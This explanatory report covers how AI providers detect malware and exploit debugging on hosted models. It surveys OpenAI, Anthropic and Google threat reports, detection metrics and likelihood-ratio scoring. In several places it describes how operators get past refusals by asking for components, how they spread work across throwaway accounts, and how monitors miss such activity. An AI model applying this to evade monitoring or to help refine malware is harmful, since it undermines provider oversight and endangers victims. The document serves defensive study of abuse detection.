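# Detecting iterative malware and exploit debugging on hosted AI models

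## What a provider sees when code is debugged with its model

People who write malicious software have to debug it like other programmers, finding out why it fails and changing it until it runs. Some of them use hosted AI models to help. These models run on their provider's servers, and customers reach them through a chat product, a coding agent or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Because every request passes through its servers, a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic can sometimes notice that someone keeps coming back with the same broken piece of malicious code, and can block the requests or close the account.

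Malware is software that damages, spies on or takes control of a computer without its owner's consent. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in other software to make that software do something its developers didn't intend. The payload is the part of an attack that does the harm once the attacker's code is running on the target. An attacker uses a command-and-control server to send orders to infected computers and collect data from them. A security product, such as an antivirus program, detects and blocks malicious code.

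In February 2024, OpenAI became the first AI developer to disclose this kind of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) named five groups, two affiliated with China and one each with Iran, North Korea and Russia, whose accounts OpenAI had closed after working with Microsoft's threat-intelligence team. Many of their requests were for routine tasks such as translation, searches of public information and help with coding errors. One of the China-affiliated groups, Charcoal Typhoon, had used the service to debug code and generate scripts. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could get from tools without AI. That judgement is now out of date. *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of OpenAI's current API documentation, classes the company's GPT-6 Cyber model as Critical for cybersecurity, the level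 above High.

Regular threat reports followed. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including scams and influence operations as well as malware. Anthropic issued reports in March, August and November 2025, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These reports describe selected cases, so the best source for a count is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which classifies the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over one year. Malware development was the most common activity, found in 560 accounts, or about two thirds. The study includes only accounts that the researchers knew enough about to classify, so the share may differ among less well-documented offenders.

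### The loop relayed by a person

Code seldom works on the first attempt, so its author runs it, reads the failure, revises the code and runs it again. This cycle is called a debugging loop. A failing run is an attempt to run or test the code that does not achieve its aim. The loop ends when the code meets a success test, which may be a unit test (a small automatic check of one function) for an ordinary developer, or a security product no longer flagging the file for a malware author.

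When someone writes a credential stealer, a program that collects saved passwords, in an ordinary chat window, they carry the code and results back and forth themselves. This is called a human-relayed loop. With the first request, the provider receives the wording, any attached files, and account data such as active hours and prompt language. The provider isn't told the purpose unless the user states it, and users have reason to leave it out. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports a case in which the model refused a Russian-speaking operator's direct requests for malicious programs. The operator then asked for components, which OpenAI described as "not inherently malicious" until somebody uses them that way.

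When the model answers with code, the provider has an exact copy of it. The user then takes the code to another machine, and the provider cannot see whether it ran, on what system, or against whom. OpenAI said that its models had executed none of the operator's tools and that it could not independently verify anything that happened off its platform.

If the run fails, the user comes back with an error message, a description of the problem or an edited version of the code. The provider sees whatever the user chooses to paste, which sometimes includes information the user should have withheld. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes user accounts potentially associated with North Korean groups. Their operators were debugging code that contained web addresses where they had staged compiled programs. Security vendors apparently did not know about these programs. OpenAI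 submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and a number of vendors now detect the programs.

The model proposes a correction and the cycle starts again. After a few rounds, the provider has a series of versions of one program, with a reported failure between each version and the next. A detection system can measure this series.

It is much harder to tell from the log how the loop ended. A conversation stops when the code passes its success test, but also when the author gives up or moves to a different model, and the log may look the same in each case. Users do switch models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who had used more than one. Even when a provider can see the debugging, it may not see what happens to the code afterward. One OpenAI user debugged code for a social-media surveillance tool, and OpenAI wrote that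 it could not see whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code.

### The loop run by an agent

A coding agent removes the need to copy and paste. It combines a hosted model with a client program that carries out the commands the model requests. When the agent runs the code and reads the result itself, the loop is agent-run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent.

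The client first sends the provider a request containing general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the agent's permissions, the folder and command shell it is working in, and the user's message. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to run a program. The client runs the command on the user's own computer, appends the output to the earlier request and sends it all back, so the model can use the result and try again. This continues until the model replies with a message instead of a tool call. One instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

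When an agent debugs the credential stealer, the provider receives the results of a failing run as tool output, without the user deciding what to paste. The agent's commands name files and folders, and if it contacts another computer, they will often contain that computer's address. If the agent also tests whether the code succeeded, that test is in the transcript too. Anthropic reported a campaign in which agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, then modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it.

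The client re-sends the conversation each time, so each new request begins with the previous one. A provider can therefore read earlier attempts in the latest request even if it has stored nothing in between. However, counting the errors in every request would count the first error message again in each later one. If every step adds one portion of text, a run of 100 steps transmits 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 portions, of which only 100 are new. Bolin explained that when a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. After that, the requests no longer contain all the early attempts word for word.

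The provider still sees only a transcript of the work, not the machine it was done on. It can't see files the agent never opens, programs the user starts by hand, or what the user later does with the finished code. To judge the code's purpose, it still has to rely on what the user typed, which may or may not be true.

When the provider also supplies the computer, it can observe execution as well as text. According to *Data usage*, a documentation page for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the agent sends prompts and model outputs over the network when it runs on a user's own machine. In the web version, the session runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, with a copy of the user's code repository, and all outbound traffic goes through a proxy that logs it for audit and abuse prevention. The provider can also restrict execution. OpenAI ran an early cloud version of Codex in a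 container without internet access while the agent was in control, which ruled out interactive attacks on outside systems.

This misuse already usually involves agents, at least at one company. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the 832 banned accounts had misused Claude Code. The figure does not show how many of them had the agent run the malicious code, since a person can also use a coding agent only to write code.

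### How the products differ

| | Chat product | API | Agent on the user's machine | Agent in the provider's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code and errors** | What the user types, pastes or uploads | What the customer's software sends | Prompts, tool calls and tool output | Prompts, tool calls, tool output and a copy of the repository |
| **Execution** | Out of sight when the user runs the code elsewhere | Out of sight, unless the customer uses a container on the provider's servers | Only as text that the agent sends back | Inside the provider's virtual machine, with outbound traffic logged |
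| **Identity** | The account | The customer organisation, and its end users only if it labels them | The account or organisation | The account or organisation |

The API column covers the widest range of situations. An API customer may be one programmer, or a company whose product has thousands of users with whom the model's provider has no direct contact. An agent built on the API will send tool output, as Codex does, while a chat service will send errors that its users paste in. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such companies attach a stable identifier for each end user to every request. If suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold and the customer has supplied no identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access because it cannot single out the person responsible.

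How far back a provider can look depends on how long it stores data. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days. These logs may include prompts, responses and automated classification results. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for 30 days under standard commercial terms. For consumers, the period is five years if they let the company use their data to improve its models and 30 days otherwise. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs that violate its usage policy for up to two years. Some business customers have arrangements under which the provider stores far less.

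### Session, account, campaign

A session is one continuous conversation or agent run. An account is a customer's registration with the service, and it may contain any number of sessions. A campaign is all the sessions and accounts that serve one malicious project.

The provider's systems record sessions and accounts, but someone has to infer that they form a campaign. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to one Russian-speaking developer of Windows malware. In the credential-theft case of October 2025, OpenAI saw a few accounts return to the same code across conversations, and took this as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing. On its own, any of those conversations might have looked like a programmer working on a technical problem.

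Several people may also share one account. OpenAI suspected that this had happened with a login among the accounts behind the surveillance tool. It placed the group in China partly because the operators worked mainland business hours, wrote in Chinese, and sent prompts in a volume and variety that suggested manual typing. Such evidence can make an attribution probable but not certain, so OpenAI described its own as "likely".

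### Refusal, monitor, investigation

Providers can stop the loop in three ways. One is refusal by the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests. A refusal takes effect within the conversation, and the user can reword the request and try again, as the operator who asked for components did.

A monitor is a system that scores traffic for misuse, separately from the model's own refusals. Anthropic's monitors are versions of Claude that are prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation while the main conversation goes on, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). If one detects a likely attempt to produce malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI introduced monitors that rerouted high-risk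 traffic to an older, less capable model, according to its *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI warned that the monitors would occasionally flag harmless work.

Human investigators can use evidence from outside the conversations, and this evidence often reveals the user's purpose, which neither form of the loop shows. Anthropic's threat-intelligence staff compare internal data with industry reporting and public code repositories, and they watch hacker forums. In the cases above, OpenAI found the North Korean accounts after a tip from an industry partner, and it tied the Russian-speaking operator to criminal groups because the accounts' users had posted about their activities in a Telegram channel.

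Three numbers describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of malicious cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious, and it depends heavily on how rare misuse is. In an invented example, 100 sessions in a million are malicious, and a monitor flags 90 of them and 1% of the harmless ones. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%. Since 1% of 999,900 harmless sessions is 9,999, reviewers must check 10,089 flagged sessions, and precision is just under 1%.

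Recall also depends on whether the provider counts sessions or campaigns. If a monitor flags one session in a campaign of fifty, recall is 2% by session and 100% by campaign, and the second figure may be more useful to a provider that investigates every flag. Neither figure can be calculated from a list of bans alone. Guru and colleagues, for example, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic caught through automated safeguards and its investigators, but the number Anthropic missed over the same year is unknown.

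## Repeated failures, converging revisions and pasted errors as signals

Each attempt in a debugging loop has a version of the code, a result and, if the code failed, an error message. Even when the user reports only some of these, the provider can measure how often the code failed, how much it changed between versions, and how many of the user's messages were about errors.

No AI provider appears to have published a misuse detector built on these measures, so any exact definition is illustrative, not an industry standard. But providers can measure failing loops. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a classifier that scores a session for evidence that something went wrong, such as errors, failed tests, retries and user complaints. Anthropic used it to study productivity in about 400,000 ordinary Claude Code sessions. In their work on banned accounts,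 Guru and colleagues mention classifiers and other detectors but no measure of repetition or similarity. OpenAI credits the discovery of the ScopeCreep accounts to a "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't explain how it works.

### Measuring the loop

The simplest measure is the failure streak, the number of consecutive failing runs on the same code. If four attempts fail and the fifth works, the streak is four.

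Education researchers have used similar measures to identify struggling students. Švábenský, Cloude and colleagues compared three of them in *Comparison of Three Programming Error Measures for Explaining Variability in CS1 Grades* (2024), using 51,095 snapshots of code from 280 students in an introductory Java course. The first was a plain count of errors. The second, the Error Quotient, is a score from 0 to 1 based on consecutive attempts to compile a program (translate it into a form the computer can run). It rises when two attempts in a row fail, and rises further if both produce the same type of error. It ignores how long the trouble lasted, so a student who meets the same error twice in a row scores 1 whether this happens once or on two separate occasions. The third, Repeated Error Density, adds up a score for every series of repeated errors, so the student would score 0.5 for one occasion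 and 1 for two.

The failure streak counts failed attempts in a row but doesn't show whether the errors are the same. *A-ProS* (2026), a study of automated programming with several models, measures this with an error repetition rate, the share of revised attempts that fail in the same way as the previous attempt. Debugging is probably progressing if a program first fails to compile, then crashes, then gives a wrong answer, but it may have stalled if the program crashes four times in a row.

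The length of a streak also depends on the model. According to *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025), the benefit of each further debugging attempt fell exponentially. A version of GPT-4 gained almost nothing by the third attempt, while a much smaller Qwen model was still solving problems at the fifth. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports an earlier experiment with up to 20 attempts, in which the last 15 added only 2.4%. All these models are old, and the numbers should not be applied to current ones. But a streak of five meant different things for different models, so a provider would have to reset any threshold when it released a new model. Ordinary traffic also changes over time. In Anthropic's data, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026.

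Similarity compares each version of the code with the previous one:

similarity = 1 − (lines changed ÷ total lines)

Here, each replaced, added or deleted line counts once, and the total is the number of lines in the longer version. A similarity of 1 means nothing changed. When the similarities rise towards 1, the revisions are converging, which usually means the author has settled the design and is fixing details.

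Counting changed lines is a crude way to measure how much a program has changed, because an editor that automatically reformats a file may alter every line without affecting what the program does. Researchers who compare compiled programs therefore remove such differences first, for instance by replacing specific values and memory addresses with placeholders, and then check which functions have changed. The opposite problem, that a one-line edit can change what a program is for, is harder to fix.

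The error-driven share is the number of error-driven prompts divided by the number of user turns. An error-driven prompt consists mainly of an error message or a report of failure. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions, divides user pushback into three types: corrections, where the user redirects the work or supplies missing information; rejections, where the user undoes or refuses the work; and failure reports, where the user says the output is broken or wrong. Only failure reports would count as error-driven.

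Debugging prompts are very common in lawful work. Anthropic (2025) analysed 500,000 coding interactions and found a "feedback loop" pattern, which includes users sending errors back to the model, in 21.3% of those in its chat product and 35.8% of those in Claude Code. In a separate survey, Anthropic's own engineers and researchers said they use Claude most often to fix code errors and to learn about existing code.

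The error-driven share is becoming less useful as agents take over running code. Anthropic (2026) notes that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks. A typical Claude Code session has only about four user turns, each triggering around ten agent actions. With four turns, the share can take only five values, and most errors never appear in the user's messages. For an agent-run loop, counting failures in the tool output makes more sense.

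### A worked example

Suppose someone writes a 200-line program with a chat model and revises it four times. The first revision changes 80 lines, so the similarity is 1 − 80/200 = 0.60. The later revisions change 30, 8 and 2 lines.

| Version | Lines changed | Similarity to previous version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Does not compile |
| 2 | 80 | 0.60 | Crashes |
| 3 | 30 | 0.85 | Crashes |
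| 4 | 8 | 0.96 | Gives wrong output |
| 5 | 2 | 0.99 | Works |

The failure streak is 4. Of the four revised versions, only version 3 fails in the same way as the one before it, so the error repetition rate is 0.25. The user sent one opening request and four reports of failure, so the error-driven share is 4/5, or 0.80. If the user leaves without reporting that version 5 works, the provider sees four failures followed by an unknown result.

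An agent could produce the same versions after a single instruction. The streak and the similarities would not change, but the error-driven share would drop from 0.80 to 0 because the only user turn would be the original request.

The provider must also decide when two versions count as the same code. If it required a similarity of at least 0.70, the first revision would count as different code and the streak would fall to 3. Small changes can also add up. If every revision changed different lines, the final program would share only 80 of its 200 lines with the first version, even though the last two revisions were small.

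Now suppose the program is a backup tool that goes through a user's folders, compresses certain files and sends them to a remote server. A data-stealing tool does the same things. Both can fail to compile, crash on an unreadable file and send an incomplete archive, and each failure can take the same number of edits to fix in both tools. Every figure in the table would then be identical. The tools differ in whether the owner of the files agreed to the transfer and in who controls the server, and the measures don't record either.

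These measures can therefore show that someone is developing a program, but not that the program is malicious. They also describe the programmer poorly. Švábenský and colleagues cite earlier work in which the Error Quotient explained only 11% of the variation in students' average assignment grades, and another study that found no difference in the quotient between high, average and low performers. The quotient also differed significantly between countries among 27,698 programmers. A provider that treated a high failure rate as suspicious might flag beginners, or users from one country more than another, for reasons unrelated to misuse.

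### Finding authors through similar files

Malware researchers have used similarity to find people developing malicious programs, although not on AI services. In *Needles in a Haystack*, Graziano, Canali and colleagues studied files submitted between 2006 and 2013 to Anubis, a public sandbox that ran suspicious programs in isolation and recorded what they did. Malware authors sometimes upload unfinished work to such services to see whether it raises an alarm.

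The researchers started with about 32 million submissions. They removed bulk uploads, files that Symantec or the scanning service VirusTotal had already seen, and files whose code they could not easily inspect, which left 121,856. They then grouped files that were more than 70% similar and had arrived within seven days of one another. The windows overlapped, so a group could include successive versions submitted over several months. This produced 5,972 groups with an average of 4.5 files each.

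An expert examined 157 of the groups by hand and labelled 66 as development, meaning that whoever submitted the files had also written them. A classifier trained on these labels found 97.4% of the development groups and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest. With a single split between training and test data, the classifier found every development group but wrongly flagged 11.1% of the others. The false-positive rate is quite uncertain because there were so few labelled examples.

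The researchers also tested which features were most useful. Those that described only the group, such as its size and whether the files formed a chain of small changes, performed worst on their own but helped in combination. Features of the programs themselves did much better, with 88.2% detection and 7.4% false positives. One of the most useful was whether a program connected back to the network it had been submitted from, which malware developers often set up to check that stolen data will reach them. Even for recognising development, the content and behaviour of the code were more informative than the size and structure of the group.

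The researchers ran the classifier on all the groups, and it flagged 3,038. They checked 20 of these at random and found no mistakes. Just under half of the flagged groups (1,474) contained a file that antivirus products identified as malicious. The rest were not all harmless, since many held small programs written to collect information about the sandbox. The classifier was trained to recognize "development", so its 97.4% figure is not a detection rate for malware.

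The setting also made the task easier than it would be for an AI provider. People use sandboxes to examine suspicious files, and the researchers had discarded more than 99% of the submissions before looking for similar ones. On a hosted model, most converging revisions come from ordinary programming, so the same method would mainly find ordinary programmers.

### The success test

The success test is better evidence of purpose because it reflects what the author is trying to achieve. An author who stops when a unit test passes wanted a function to give the right answer, while one who stops when a security product no longer flags a file wanted the file to go undetected. Many programmers need several attempts to fix a crash, but relatively few make repeated attempts to get a file past an antivirus program.

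Failures often reveal what the user is testing for, even if the provider never sees the loop succeed. "The archive is incomplete" and "the file is still being detected" are both error-driven prompts and count equally toward the failure streak, but only the second shows that the user is testing against a security product. A provider that stored only the number of failures would lose the error text, which is more useful evidence than the count.

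*Needles in a Haystack* describes a group of three nearly identical versions of a program. In the second version, the developer had added a check that recognised the sandbox and made the program stop after five seconds. The third version only adjusted the sensitivity of that check. Reading the changed lines makes it clear that the developer was trying to avoid analysis. Similarity alone would not distinguish these edits from a programmer's ordinary tuning of a setting.

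In the same study, antivirus results did not improve the classifier's accuracy, which seems to count against the success test. However, the researchers had collected those results months or even years after the files arrived, and they were trying to separate development from other submissions, not malicious development from lawful development. They did not test whether the way an author reacts when a file is detected reveals the author's purpose, and that question still seems to have no published answer.

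Transcripts also often lack evidence of success. Anthropic's productivity study used a classifier to look for firm evidence, such as passing test suites, changes saved to a code repository or confirmation from the user. Among sessions whose users had at least intermediate expertise, 91–92% succeeded at least partly, but only 28–33% were full successes backed by firm evidence. Some of the gap consists of partial successes, and the rest consists of full successes without firm evidence in the transcript.

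The test in a malicious debugging loop does not always reveal malicious intent. One group that Anthropic described in September 2026 edited exploit code until it worked against laboratory copies of the targeted product. A security researcher proving a flaw to the product's maker also needs an exploit that works on a laboratory copy.

### Three hard cases

When an antivirus product wrongly flags a small software company's installer, the developer may change and rescan it until the warning disappears. Someone trying to hide malware uses the same test for success and may describe the problem in the same words.

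The changes between versions are a better guide here. A lawful developer can remove the component that caused the alarm, add a digital signature that identifies the company, or report the false alarm to the antivirus vendor. Someone hiding malware needs to keep the harmful function and disguise it. The provider therefore has to check what the program does and whether the revisions make that easier or harder to see. Some lawful companies also disguise their code to prevent copying, so this check won't settle every case.

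A penetration tester is harder to tell apart from an attacker. Organisations hire these specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester may need a program that security products don't detect, to show the client whether its defences would notice a real intruder. The success test, the code and the revisions can all match a criminal's. The client's permission makes the work lawful, but the contract usually isn't in the transcript, and a criminal could falsely claim to have one. Anthropic directs higher-risk dual-use work to a verification programme for defenders, which supplies evidence about the customer that analysing the loop can't.

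A student who practises writing exploits on a deliberately vulnerable program is likely to fail often. In the Java course that Švábenský and colleagues studied, a newly introduced assignment accounted for 22,450 of the 51,095 snapshots because students needed more attempts. An exploit exercise could easily produce a long failure streak, repeated errors and a high error-driven share, and the student completes it by getting the exploit to work.

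The target is the most useful evidence in this case. The lawful explanation is strong if the vulnerable program comes from a well-known course and runs on the student's own machine, but it becomes much weaker if the same user then turns the technique on a company's public server. Calling the work an exercise proves little, since attackers can do the same.

The success test distinguishes malicious users well from most programmers, much less well from people whose installers trigger false alarms, and barely at all from penetration testers, so a provider has to combine it with other evidence.

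### Combining weak evidence

Some of that evidence doesn't depend on loops. A single prompt can be incriminating, for example if it asks for ransomware, and a monitor can score it without knowing what came before, whereas measuring a loop requires at least two attempts. Account data, such as the email address, sign-in pattern and links to other accounts, describe the customer rather than the code. The ScopeCreep developer used a temporary email address for each account, made one small improvement to the code and then abandoned the account. There was hardly a loop to measure in any one session, but the accounts were unusual.

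Another source of evidence is a match with known malicious infrastructure, such as the address of a command-and-control server listed by security companies. Such a match can be very strong evidence, but it only works for servers that someone has already identified.

A likelihood ratio puts these different kinds of evidence on one scale:

likelihood ratio = share of malicious sessions with the evidence ÷ share of lawful sessions with the evidence

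A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally common in malicious and benign sessions, so it doesn't help the provider tell them apart. A ratio of 20 means it is 20 times as common in malicious sessions. The following figures are invented and apply to sessions in which someone is debugging code.

| Evidence | Malicious sessions | Lawful sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long failure streak with converging revisions | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
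| Attempts to stop a security product flagging a file | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| Account opened with a temporary email address | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Contact with a known malicious server | 5% | 0.001% | 5,000 |

The provider combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their ratios, then multiplying the result by the starting odds that a session is malicious. The loop, the success test and the email address together give 1.2 × 20 × 3 = 72. If one session in 10,000 is malicious, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, and this evidence raises them to about 1 to 139. The session is far more suspicious than average but still probably lawful. Contact with the known server would raise the odds to about 36 to 1 in favour of misuse. Nearly all of the change comes from the server and the success test, while the shape of the loop has little effect.

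Multiplying the ratios only works if the pieces of evidence are independent within each group, and the measures of a loop are not. A user with many failing runs will usually also make many small revisions and paste many errors. If each of these three signs has a ratio of 1.5, multiplying them gives about 3.4. But if they always appear together, the correct figure is still 1.5, because the second and third signs add no new information. It is safer to treat the whole loop as a single piece of evidence, or to measure how often the full combination occurs in each group.

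If the provider could not see the success test, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If it could see the whole loop and found no sign of testing against a security product, the ratio is 80% divided by 99%, or about 0.81. This lowers the odds slightly, since most malicious sessions in the example don't involve such testing either.

The right ratio also depends on who the lawful users are. If 20% of sessions by verified penetration testers involve getting past a security product, the ratio for that evidence is 1 within this group, down from 20. Contact with a malicious server is also weaker evidence among malware analysts, who have good reason to examine one. A provider that knows the customer's profession should compare the session with others from that profession rather than with all programming sessions.

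Published systems use related ideas without calculating likelihood ratios. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list signs of manipulation in the conversation before each reply, such as a task split into innocent-looking parts. The model then makes the best case for a lawful user and the best case for an attacker, rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10, and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or refuse. Across seven multi-message attack methods, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 31.4% with the best competing defence and 74.9% with no defence. The model still complied with 93.3% of requests in tests for excessive refusal. However, the attacks were attempts to talk a model into a harmful answer, not long debugging loops, and the plausibility ratings are a model's judgements, not measured frequencies.

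Guru and colleagues score banned accounts by adding up points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They chose addition because multiplication would reduce the score to zero if any component were zero. Their example is a beginner with no malicious intent who accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself, which the provider should still want to know about. A provider might reasonably use their score to measure how concerning a case is and a likelihood ratio to help decide whether the user is malicious.

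The biggest practical difficulty is finding real figures to replace the invented ones. A provider would need a representative sample of malicious sessions, but it only has the ones it caught. If its existing monitors look for attempts to get past security products, such attempts will be overrepresented among the accounts it has banned, and it will overestimate their likelihood ratio. Sessions that appear lawful are easier to collect, but some of them will be malicious ones that nobody noticed.

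## Malware refined through chat, with the code run elsewhere

In many of the cases in providers' threat reports, a person appears to have relayed code and results between the model and the machine running the code. OpenAI's two most detailed descriptions of malware development, from June and October 2025, involve people who organised this work in opposite ways.

### Two Russian-speaking developers

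The developer in the ScopeCreep case hid Windows malware in a fake copy of Crosshair-X, a program that draws an aiming mark on the screen for video-game players. Anyone who downloaded the fake from a public code repository and ran it started a loader, a small program that fetches more malicious files. The developer designed the malware to stay on the computer unnoticed, steal passwords and other data, and send an alert about each new victim.

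According to OpenAI, the developer pasted code that was failing to make a secure web request into one conversation and asked ChatGPT to debug it. Other conversations dealt with certificate errors, moving the command-and-control server to software fit for regular use, and changing the settings of Windows' built-in antivirus program. The developer also asked for help with errors in the code that reported new victims to a Telegram channel. Web request and certificate errors are common in lawful work, but it is much harder to find a lawful explanation for code that reports newly compromised computers.

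The operator OpenAI described in October 2025 was working on a remote-access trojan, a program that poses as something harmless and gives an attacker control of the computer. They were also developing credential stealers, tools for taking cryptocurrency, and features to avoid detection. Many of the prompts required detailed knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, while others automated simple chores such as generating passwords in bulk and applying for jobs.

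| | ScopeCreep | The October operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Accounts** | One conversation each, about one small improvement, then abandoned | A small number, used repeatedly |
| **Repetition that OpenAI described** | Requests for further features and fixes, spread over the accounts | Changes to the same code across conversations |
| **Stated means of detection** | A "scaled cyber abuse detection process" | None |
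| **Evidence outside ChatGPT** | The repository, and samples on VirusTotal | Posts in a Telegram channel for criminal groups |
| **Assessed effect** | Probably in use, but no sign of wide distribution; functions not particularly novel | No evidence of novel capabilities |

OpenAI could compare the October operator's versions fairly directly because they were in a few accounts. With ScopeCreep, it had to link the accounts before it could see a single project. Even then, the similarity between versions might have been a poor guide. Versions become more alike when a developer is fixing the last few bugs, but the ScopeCreep developer kept asking for new features, and the similarity need not rise towards 1 when a program gains a function at every step.

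OpenAI caught both developers, but the two reports don't show whether opening a new account for every change helps a developer avoid detection. They don't give the number of conversations or the time that passed before OpenAI noticed, and a developer who used the same method successfully would not be in a report.

OpenAI seems to have detected the ScopeCreep operation fairly early. It believed it had the chance to do so because the developer had turned to its models to work faster. OpenAI banned the accounts, and the company that hosted the code took down the repository.

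### Clusters with links to known campaigns

OpenAI reported two more groups of accounts in October 2025. Users in the first group wrote mainly in Korean and used each account mainly for one task, such as adapting a browser extension for Apple's Safari or configuring a private network server. Many of the accounts were active only for short periods. OpenAI also saw users debug scripts that extracted saved passwords and cookies from browsers, and troubleshoot transactions with cryptocurrency wallets.

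When each account is used for only one subject, a provider may see a whole debugging loop in one account and still learn little about its purpose, because a task such as adapting a browser extension is also normal programming work. OpenAI placed many of the requests in a "gray zone", where the same prompt could come from a lawful programmer or an attacker. Other requests were more revealing, including some to draft phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) and to imitate the web pages that check whether a visitor is human.

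The security company Trellix had described phishing attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions, and the accounts matched its report in language, working hours and subject matter. OpenAI considered this consistent with what researchers know of North Korean groups but said it could not independently make the attribution. It found no evidence that its models had generated the malware in the Trellix campaigns, although the same people may have been using ChatGPT at the time.

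OpenAI had a more specific link for a Chinese-language cluster. At least one user had registered with an email address that, according to public reporting, had also been used to send phishing messages. The cluster's activity overlapped with that of groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity track, and its targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks.

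These users asked ChatGPT to write phishing emails and to debug or modify their tools. Over several sessions they worked towards a basic command-and-control program. They had the model draft or repair the encrypted connection between the program's two halves, and they wanted the program to handle larger messages without crashing. Details of the code overlapped with malware that Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. OpenAI judged the users technically competent but unsophisticated, because they discussed the finer points of encryption but then relied on a single fixed key.

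OpenAI concluded that its model had given this cluster no novel offensive capability, but it listed "quicker adjustments when something failed" among the advantages the users were seeking. Any programmer gets that advantage from debugging with a model.

### Three cases involving Claude

Two of the people in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) seem to have depended on a model much more heavily. One was a seller in the United Kingdom who used Claude to develop ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so an attacker can demand payment. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025 and charged $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought this person could not have written the encryption or debugged the more complex parts without Claude.

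Over months, the seller directed Claude through successive versions of the malware. Early versions had basic encryption and some means of evading detection. Later ones hindered analysis and stopped victims recovering their files, and the latest had more advanced delivery and a system for remote control. Anthropic did not say how it found the seller, how often the code had failed, or whether the seller had used the chat product or an agent.

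After the ban, Anthropic introduced new ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware. Detecting uploads and modifications is particularly relevant when a user runs the code elsewhere and reports the results in the chat. The first request may contain no code, but a user who returns with a failure often has to include the program, so a monitor can examine it as well as the question.

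The second person, a developer who worked mainly in Russian and English, understood Windows well but relied on Claude for most of the implementation. The developer also used Claude to revise the code to make it more reliable and harder to detect. Anthropic found the activity with Clio, an automated tool that analyses how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. The developer used the chat product, the API and Claude Code, so the case may also include agent-run loops.

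Samples of this malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. They came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a possible sign that the malware was already in use. The developer may also have uploaded some of them to test whether security products would flag the code. If so, a provider that searched services like VirusTotal for code its model had recently written might find evidence of the success test, which is often missing from the conversation.

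The third case ended before any debugging began. On 22 October 2024, a North Korean group that infects software developers through fake job offers opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of them immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt. Anthropic therefore had to infer what the accounts were for from the group's earlier behaviour. The group had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already linked to North Korea. The ban may have kept Claude out of the campaign, but the campaign continued. The group went on to develop new malware, and outside researchers counted more than 140 victims.

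### Troubleshooting with Gemini

Google's cases mostly involve government-backed groups that security researchers already track. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described activity throughout August 2025 by APT41, a group backed by the Chinese state. The group asked Gemini, Google's model, for help with disguising code and with the code of several tools, including its own command-and-control program. The February 2026 edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes users, probably from the same group, who used Gemini to troubleshoot in real time and to translate code between programming languages. Several times they gave Gemini the instructions for an open-source tool and asked how to use it.

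APT42, which works for the Iranian government, tried to build and test a tool that would let its operators search sensitive personal data in plain language, for instance to find a phone number's owner or track someone's travel. By the February edition, it was also using Gemini to debug and generate code for new malware and other attack tools. In both cases, Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the group's accounts and other assets, and Google DeepMind used the findings to strengthen the model and its classifiers.

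Google gave few details of individual debugging loops. Its clearest example of repeated use is UNC795, another group based in China, which returned several days a week to troubleshoot code, do research and develop tools for intrusions. A professional programmer may use a model just as regularly, so frequent use is informative only when there is another reason to suspect the user.

Members of the Iranian group TEMP.Zagros asked for help with a script that received and ran encrypted commands. The code they pasted contained the domain of their command-and-control server and the encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. Code under development often contains working addresses and keys, and developers can easily forget them while trying to fix an error.

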